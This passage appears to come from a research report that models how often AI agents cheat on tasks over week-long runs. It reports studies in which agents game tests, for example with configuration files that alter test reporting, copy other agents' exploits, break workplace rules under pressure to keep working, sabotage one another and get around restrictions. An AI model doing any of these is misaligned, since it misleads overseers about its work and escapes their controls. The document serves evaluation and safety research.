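Other models' solve rates are the simplest measure of task difficulty. Kwa and colleagues report an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they complete, so these rates are a useful but imperfect guide to what a new agent will find hard.

Raw solve rates also fall with length, even if the work gets no harder. Ord's constant-hazard model of failure suggests correcting for this by dividing −log(success rate) by the human time in hours. Suppose that models succeed in 70% of runs on a one-hour task and 6% of runs on an eight-hour task. Both tasks have a failure hazard of roughly 0.35 per hour, so models fail the long task more often only because it contains more work. If the failure hazard falls during a task, this correction will make long tasks look too easy.

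Another option is to measure difficulty as the difference between a task's observed success rate and the rate predicted from its length. This difference has no linear correlation with length, so the interval for b becomes narrower. However, the estimated effect of length then includes the effect of any difficulty that normally accompanies it. Suppose that b is really 0.5, that one unit of difficulty doubles the cumulative hazard, and that difficulty rises by one unit with each tenfold increase in length. The regression would then give an estimate of 0.8 for b. That estimate is useful for predicting cheating on typical longer tasks, but it does not separate length from difficulty.

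Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, estimates the ability of every agent and the difficulty of every task together. In one common version,

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (ability − difficulty)))

where k measures how sharply the task distinguishes strong agents from weak ones. If k is 1, an agent with an ability of 1 passes a task of difficulty 0 in 73% of runs and a task of difficulty 2 in 27%. This approach is better than raw solve rates when different agents have attempted different tasks, because a 50% pass rate among strong agents indicates a harder task than a 50% pass rate among weak ones.

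METR's time-horizon model has a similar form, but Kwa and colleagues set each task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of its human time. This gives them results in hours and requires fewer parameters. But because their model defines difficulty by length, an analyst who wants to separate the two has to estimate difficulty from the pass records. Even then, the estimates will tend to rise with length, and they will be imprecise if only a few agents have attempted each task.

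Kwa and colleagues also rated tasks for "messiness" by counting how many of 16 properties each one had, such as an environment that changes by itself or mistakes that can't be undone. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas they estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each additional messiness point lowered average success by about 8 percentage points.

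An agent's cheating can't distort these ratings, because they don't depend on its results. But messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not. Messiness also correlates with length, and very few short tasks had high scores, so the ratings don't fill the missing cell. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they chose properties they expected to trouble the models of the time, which may make the ratings less suitable for later models. Some of the properties also affect exploit opportunity. For example, letting the agent query a checking program only a few times makes a task resource-limited, but it also makes the checker harder to game.

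The time agents spend on a task is a poor measure of its difficulty because it also measures length. Roth and colleagues found more cheating on harder tasks, but they classified difficulty by how long models took to solve the tasks. Whether a task was solved can also mix difficulty with time spent. Bouke calculates from developers' figures that out-of-scope coordination by agents was about 47 times as common on tasks that were never solved as on solved ones. Unsolved tasks are presumably harder, but agents may also have worked on them for longer.

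#### The agent's own solve rate

Cheating can distort an agent's solve rate, the most obvious measure of how difficult a task is for that agent. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks of equal length 100 times each, cheats only in runs it would otherwise have failed, and passes whenever it cheats. On the easier task, it passes honestly in 70 runs, cheats in 2 and fails in 28. On the harder task, it passes honestly in 20, cheats in 60 and fails in 20.

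| How runs with cheating count | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| As passes | 72% | 80% |
| Dropped | 71% | 50% |
| As failures | 70% | 20% |

If cheating counts as passing, the harder task looks easier, and the regression would suggest that agents cheat more on easy tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports win rates for games without cheating, which corresponds to the second row. This measure puts the two tasks in the right order but understates the difference between them. The distortion also depends on the exploit. In the same benchmark, reading a hidden solution consistently raised the win rate, while exploiting bugs in the game code raised it only in some games.

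Counting cheating as failure can also bias the regression. Suppose the agent can pass a task honestly 70% of the time but cheats in a random 60 of 100 runs. Its recorded success rate would be 28%, and the task would look hard because the agent had cheated on it. A regression would then show that measured difficulty predicts cheating, even if actual difficulty has no effect.

A better measure of difficulty is the same agent's success rate on a version of the task without the exploit. A factorial experiment provides this automatically. With existing data, the analyst has to use other agents' solve rates and check them for cheating too, because a leaked answer file may have inflated them all.

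## What each model predicts for a week of autonomous work

Most measurements of cheating come from runs that last minutes or hours, but developers have begun to let agents work for days. To forecast cheating over a week, an evaluator has to extrapolate from a rate measured over a shorter period, using one of the models above. The models give nearly the same forecast for a few hours but very different ones for a week, and the forecast also depends on how the evaluator defines "a week".

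### What counts as a week

A week of work can mean about 40 hours of human work or 168 hours of an agent running day and night, which can be very different amounts of work. Every task in the benchmark by Desai and colleagues would take a human at least a week, but agents get at most 10 hours. If the median run of 2,347 steps lasts five hours, the agent takes about 470 steps an hour, or about 79,000 in 168 hours.

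If this agent has a constant hazard and cheats in 1% of its running hours, it would cheat at least once in 4.9% of five-hour runs and 82% of 168-hour runs, although either length could be called a week's work.

The forecast has to use the same unit as the original measurement. If the 1% comes from tasks that take a human an hour, a week of human work is 40 units. If it comes from the first hour of running time, a week without a break is 168 units. Neither unit is a perfect measure of how many chances an agent has to cheat. An agent that spends ten hours waiting for a program to finish has few chances, and an agent can also repeat steps. In the runs of Desai and colleagues, 32% of tool calls exactly repeated an earlier call when the agent used the Terminus 2 scaffold, compared with 4% for Claude Code. At those rates, 79,000 calls with Terminus 2 contain about as many new actions as 56,000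 with Claude Code.

### Five forecasts from the same first hour

The table gives the chance that an agent cheats at least once by the end of each period, assuming it cheats during the first hour in 1% of runs and keeps working after that hour.

| Model | 1 hour | 4 hours | 40 hours | 168 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-task rate | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Exploits in only 5% of environments | 1% | 3.0% | 5% | 5% |
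| Falling hazard (shape 0.6) | 1% | 2.3% | 8.8% | 19.5% |
| Constant hazard | 1% | 3.9% | 33% | 82% |
| Rising hazard (shape 1.3) | 1% | 5.9% | 70% | Over 99.9% |

The three hazard rows are calculated from the cumulative hazard in the first hour, −ln(0.99), or 0.01005. Over t hours, the cumulative hazard is 0.01005 × t^b, where b is the shape. With a shape of 0.6, t^b is 9.15 at 40 hours, so the cumulative hazard is 0.092 and the chance of cheating is 1 − e^(−0.092), or 8.8%. With a shape of 1, the cumulative hazard is 0.402 and the chance of cheating is 33%.

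The second row shows a model in which 5% of environments contain an exploit the agent can reach, and the agent has a 20% chance of using it in each hour. The first-hour rate is 5% × 20%, or 1%. By four hours, the agent has cheated in 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%, of the runs in exploitable environments, which is 3.0% of all runs. By 40 hours, it has cheated in practically all the runs in exploitable environments, and the rate across all runs can't exceed 5% however long the agent works.

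The highest forecast is six times the lowest at four hours and a hundred times the lowest at 168 hours. An evaluator with only four-hour data could therefore find several of these models acceptable and still have no useful forecast for the week.

The shape of 0.6 is the value Ord reported for task failure, and it may come from differences between tasks. The value of 1.3 and the figures for exploitable environments are only illustrations. The earlier, rough comparisons over long ranges gave values of b between 0.4 and 0.55 for cheating, which would put the 168-hour forecast between 7.5% and 15.5%.

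The starting rate can matter as much as the choice of hazard model. In 200 runs each, Desai and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 submitted work containing an exploit in 26% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. If those runs lasted five hours, a falling hazard with a shape of 0.6 would imply a 92% chance of at least one exploit in 168 hours for GPT-5.5 and 4% for Claude Opus 4.7. A constant hazard would imply over 99.9% and 15.5%. GPT-5.5's chance under the falling hazard is therefore still far higher than Claude's under the constant hazard, although the Claude estimates are based on only one run with an exploit.

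### One long task or many short ones

An agent's risk of cheating during a week of work depends on whether it stays in one codebase or does unrelated tasks, because each new environment is another chance to encounter an exploit. If the agent does 40 one-hour tasks in 40 fresh environments, with a 1% chance of cheating in each, the chance that it cheats at least once is 1 − 0.99^40, or 33%. This holds for every model in the table, including the one in which only 5% of environments are exploitable, because the chance of cheating in the first hour is 1% in all of them.

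| Model | One 40-hour task | Five 8-hour tasks | Forty 1-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-task rate | 1% | 4.9% | 33% |
| Exploits in only 5% of environments | 5% | 19% | 33% |
| Falling hazard (shape 0.6) | 8.8% | 16% | 33% |
| Constant hazard | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Rising hazard (shape 1.3) | 70% | 53% | 33% |

Splitting the work into short tasks reduces cheating only if the hazard rises during a task. If the hazard falls, or the risk depends on the environment, splitting increases cheating. A company that limits every run to an hour as a precaution could increase cheating if each run begins in a new environment.

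Restarting the agent for each of forty one-hour sessions in the same repository would leave the second model's forecast at 5%. The per-task forecast would rise to 33% if the agent decides afresh in each session whether to cheat, but would stay at 1% if the environment determines whether it cheats.

Real projects fall between the two extremes. An agent that spends a week on one program may still install libraries, log in to new services and receive new tests, any of which could introduce an exploit that wasn't there on the first day.

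### When the later hours are worse

The forecasts also assume that the work stays the same throughout the week. Suppose an agent has a hazard of 1% per hour for 30 hours of routine work, then 3% per hour for 10 hours of hard work. The chance of at least one cheat is 45%, compared with 33% if the hazard stayed at 1%, and the ten hard hours contribute slightly more to the cumulative hazard than the thirty routine ones. An analyst who fitted a single curve to these runs would see the hazard rise over time, even though the increase came entirely from the harder work.

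Agents can also get stuck without the task getting harder. Desai and colleagues found long stretches in which an agent repeated the same tool call, 877 times in a row in one run. With Claude Code, the pass rate was 41.9% among runs with the shortest stretches and 3.2% among those with the longest. A stalled agent seems more likely to cheat than one that is making progress, so stalling could raise the hazard late in a run. But the net effect is uncertain, because an agent that only repeats itself is not opening new files.

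Forgetting is another possible cause. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work for hours, days or even weeks. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and that training them to remember better produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. If the forgotten instruction banned some shortcut, the hazard would rise as the model forgot it, and better training could move the same kind of agent to a lower row of the table.

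An agent that has to keep going for a week may also lose its main honest alternative, which is to stop and report a problem. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unfinished-Bench* with 97 simulated office tasks that the agent can complete only by breaking a workplace rule, such as by making a payment without a required signature. Rule-breaking is broader than cheating, since it need not involve a test or a score, but the agent faces a similar choice.

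Twelve models attempted each task with and without pressure to continue. The pressure consisted of a prompt not to stop until the job was done and software that sent the agent back to work up to six times if it stopped early. With pressure, the violation rate rose from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule appeared only in an internal document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user stated it in the instructions. The median run grew from 22 to 41 tool calls.

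The additional tool calls alone would be expected to produce increases of about this size. Without pressure, six models broke the documented rules in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. If each model had its own constant probability of first breaking a rule at each tool call, going from 22 calls to 41 would raise the average rate across the twelve models to between 43% and 46%. The same calculation for user-stated rules gives about 8.5%.

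The timing weakens this explanation. In half of the runs where the agent broke a rule only under pressure, it did so before the software first sent it back to work, so the opening instruction may have made agents more willing to break rules as well as keeping them at work. Lee and colleagues also tried sending a neutral notice whenever the agent stopped, without telling it to continue. In 23 of 24 comparisons, violations did not differ significantly from those without pressure. An extra turn by itself therefore seems to have little effect on violations, although an agent that received only a notice may have stopped again.

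A weekly forecast should take its first-hour rate from runs with the same instructions about stopping as the week-long run. A 1% rate among agents that were free to give up could be too low for an agent told it must finish, however the hazard changes over time.

### Agents that copy one another

A week-long project may involve many agents that share code and notes, so one agent's cheat can raise the others' hazard of cheating. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small open models until the models exploited a weak test program, then gave those models' passing submissions to other models as examples for new tasks. They counted a submission as cheating only if it contained a known exploit, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter check.

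When given ten examples from the source whose exploit was copied most often, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. That exploit was a configuration file that changed how tests reported their results. Claude Opus 4.7 copied a second source's cruder exploit, which ended the test program early, in only 19% of submissions. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because the configuration file looks more like part of an ordinary test setup.

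GPT-5.5's cheating rate was low on first attempts but rose after failure. When its first submission failed and it received the error messages, it went on to cheat in 14.5% of cases after seeing three examples and 25% after seeing ten. A forecast based only on first attempts would miss this increase.

Hu and colleagues also derived a condition for cheating to spread from one round of agents to the next. Let x be the share of passing submissions that contain a cheat, and suppose that each agent sees k of them. When x is small, the chance that an agent sees exactly one cheat is about kx, and the chance that it sees more than one is negligible. If an agent that sees one cheat copies it with probability θ, the next round contains cheats at a rate of kxθ. Most passing submissions are still honest, and these occur at a rate u, the chance that an agent solves the task without help from a cheat. The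 share of cheats in the next round is therefore about

x × kθ/u

The share of cheats grows if kθ/u is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Suppose each agent sees five submissions and copies a lone cheat 10% of the time. On hard tasks that agents solve honestly in 40% of attempts, kθ/u is 1.25, and a 1% share would grow to about 3% after five rounds. On easier tasks with an 80% solve rate, kθ/u is 0.625, and the share would fall to about 0.1%. Agents are equally willing to copy in both cases, but cheating spreads on the hard tasks because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats.

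The experiments broadly fit this account. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains of agents after its source had left, and it increased in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents as the comments justifying the exploit in the copied code became more persuasive. However, the first cheats came from models that had learned to cheat in training, so the results show how fast cheating can spread once it starts but don't measure how often it would start in a normal week.

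*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* tested ordinary models on ImpossibleBench problems that nobody can pass honestly. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. The paper also tested networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, while on another, no other agent cheated.

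The spread of cheating also varies between models in ways that are hard to predict. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while several OpenAI models readily copied the cheat. Hu and colleagues found nearly the reverse order with an older Claude model and GPT-5.5. The risk for a team of agents therefore depends on the kind of exploit as well as the team's models.

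Reviewing the work before other agents see it should slow the spread of cheating. In tests by Hu and colleagues, every reviewing model reduced the number of cheats that got through. But reviewers also rejected some honest solutions, and most let more cheats pass when they could see that the code had passed the weak tests. Rejecting a cheat is not enough to stop the spread if other agents can still see it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat, even though an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all of the cheats they saw. Warnings from honest agents worked better, keeping cheating in the networks to 12% instead of 30%.

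Agents can also fail together without copying each other, because instances of one model tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents started the same project at once, 18 gave their code branch the same name. Suppose ten agents each have a 20% chance of cheating during the week. If they behave independently, the chance that at least one cheats is 89%. If they all make the same decision, the chance is 20%, but if one cheats, all ten do. On average, two agents cheat in either case.

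### Whether, how often and how badly

An agent that cheats in few weeks can average as many hours of cheating as one that cheats in most weeks. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of cheating in each of a week's 168 hours, it will cheat in 1.68 hours per week on average, and at least once in 82% of weeks. If a second agent spends 5% of weeks in an exploitable environment, cheats in 20% of hours there, and never cheats in other weeks, it will also average 1.68 hours per week. But it will cheat in only about 5% of weeks, for about 34 hours in each.

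A customer who needs one particular week's work to be free of cheating would much prefer the second agent. A company that runs thousands of agents and suffers the same loss from every cheat would expect the same total loss from either. But the second agent's risk would be easier to reduce, because the company could find and repair the few bad environments.

If the first agent instead cheated in every hour after its first cheat, much as agents did in the series of Wordle games, the chance of any cheating in the week would still be 82%, but the average number of hours in which it cheated would rise from 1.7 to 87.

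Counting cheats also gives a harmless lookup the same weight as a deleted database. The results of Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure to continue raises some kinds of misconduct more than others. Violations of documented rules rose by 22 percentage points where the agent could bypass an approval or a change restriction, and by 16 where it could weaken a security control. They rose by only 3 where it could leak data, and that increase might be due to chance. A forecast of harm therefore needs a separate rate for each kind of action and an estimate of how much harm each would do. Timing also matters, because an invented result on the first day may undermine everything the agent builds on it.

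### How many runs would tell the models apart

The four-hour forecasts for a constant and a falling hazard are 3.9% and 2.3%. To tell them apart, an evaluator can test whether the observed rate is lower than a constant hazard predicts. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the required number of runs is approximately

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

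where p₀ is the rate under a constant hazard and p₁ the rate under a falling one. Four-hour runs give about 930. At 40 hours the forecasts are 33% and 8.8%, and the same formula gives about 23.

| Length of each run | Constant hazard | Falling hazard | Runs needed | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 3.9% | 2.3% | 930 | 3,720 |
| 40 hours | 33% | 8.8% | 23 | 920 |
| 168 hours | 82% | 19.5% | 4 | 672 |

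Fewer long runs are needed, and they cost less in total. The formula is unreliable for samples as small as four, but an exact calculation supports the last row. If the evaluator rejects a constant hazard when at most one of four week-long runs contains cheating, the test has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting a hazard that is constant and an 83% chance of detecting the falling hazard if it is present.

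These numbers depend on the evaluator already knowing that the first-hour rate is 1%. Estimating that rate precisely takes many runs. Even ten cheats in 1,000 one-hour runs would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the true rate were 0.5%, a constant hazard would predict 18% over 40 hours instead of 33%, and distinguishing 18% from 8.8% would take about 110 runs.

The runs should also be spread across many environments, since under the limited-exploit model 23 runs in one environment would probably all be honest or all contain cheating. Even then, the limited-exploit model is harder to distinguish from a falling hazard, because their 40-hour forecasts are close, at 5% and 8.8%. Telling them apart would take about 380 runs of 40 hours or 44 runs of 168 hours.

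Recording when each run first cheats would help distinguish the models. Among runs that cheat within 40 hours, the share that do so in the first ten hours would be 29% if the hazard is constant, 45% if it falls with a shape parameter of 0.6, and 89% if only a few environments are exploitable. This comparison doesn't require the evaluator to know the first-hour rate so precisely.

### Evidence from runs of many hours

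Some benchmarks are now long enough to start such a test. Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* reports that agents work for an average of 11 hours on each task in FrontierSWE, a set of programming and research problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a later version with up to 20 hours per task and five runs of each. At 20 hours, a constant hazard starting from 1% predicts a cheating rate of 18%, and a falling hazard predicts 5.9%. About 60 independent runs could distinguish the two. Twelve tasks with five runs each would give 60 runs, but runs on the same task are correlated, so an evaluator would need more tasks.

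Anthropic let groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game for 12 hours. In a separate experiment with four-hour runs, it gave three agents incompatible instructions for the same software, and they soon began to sabotage one another. Runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and some agents removed their own harmful code and asked for a human to intervene. Sabotage is not the same as cheating on a task, but these runs show that an agent's conduct can get better as well as worse while it works.

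OpenAI's account covers the longest runs, but it describes incidents instead of rates. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, while the long-running model often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. In one case, finding a way around took about an hour, so a 30-minute evaluation would have recorded nothing. OpenAI paused access, added a monitor that follows the whole run and can halt it, then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

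Persistence and sharing can also combine outside planned experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that agents in one incident used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board, which increased what they could do. In such a group, the first agent to find an exploit may determine the hazard for the others.

OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. The strength of that evidence depends on how many hours the model worked. If it had worked for 1,000 hours without a serious incident, the 95% upper limit on a constant hazard would be about 0.3% per hour, which allows a 40% chance of at least one serious incident in a 168-hour week. Lowering the upper limit on weekly risk to 1% would take about 50,000 hours without a serious incident.
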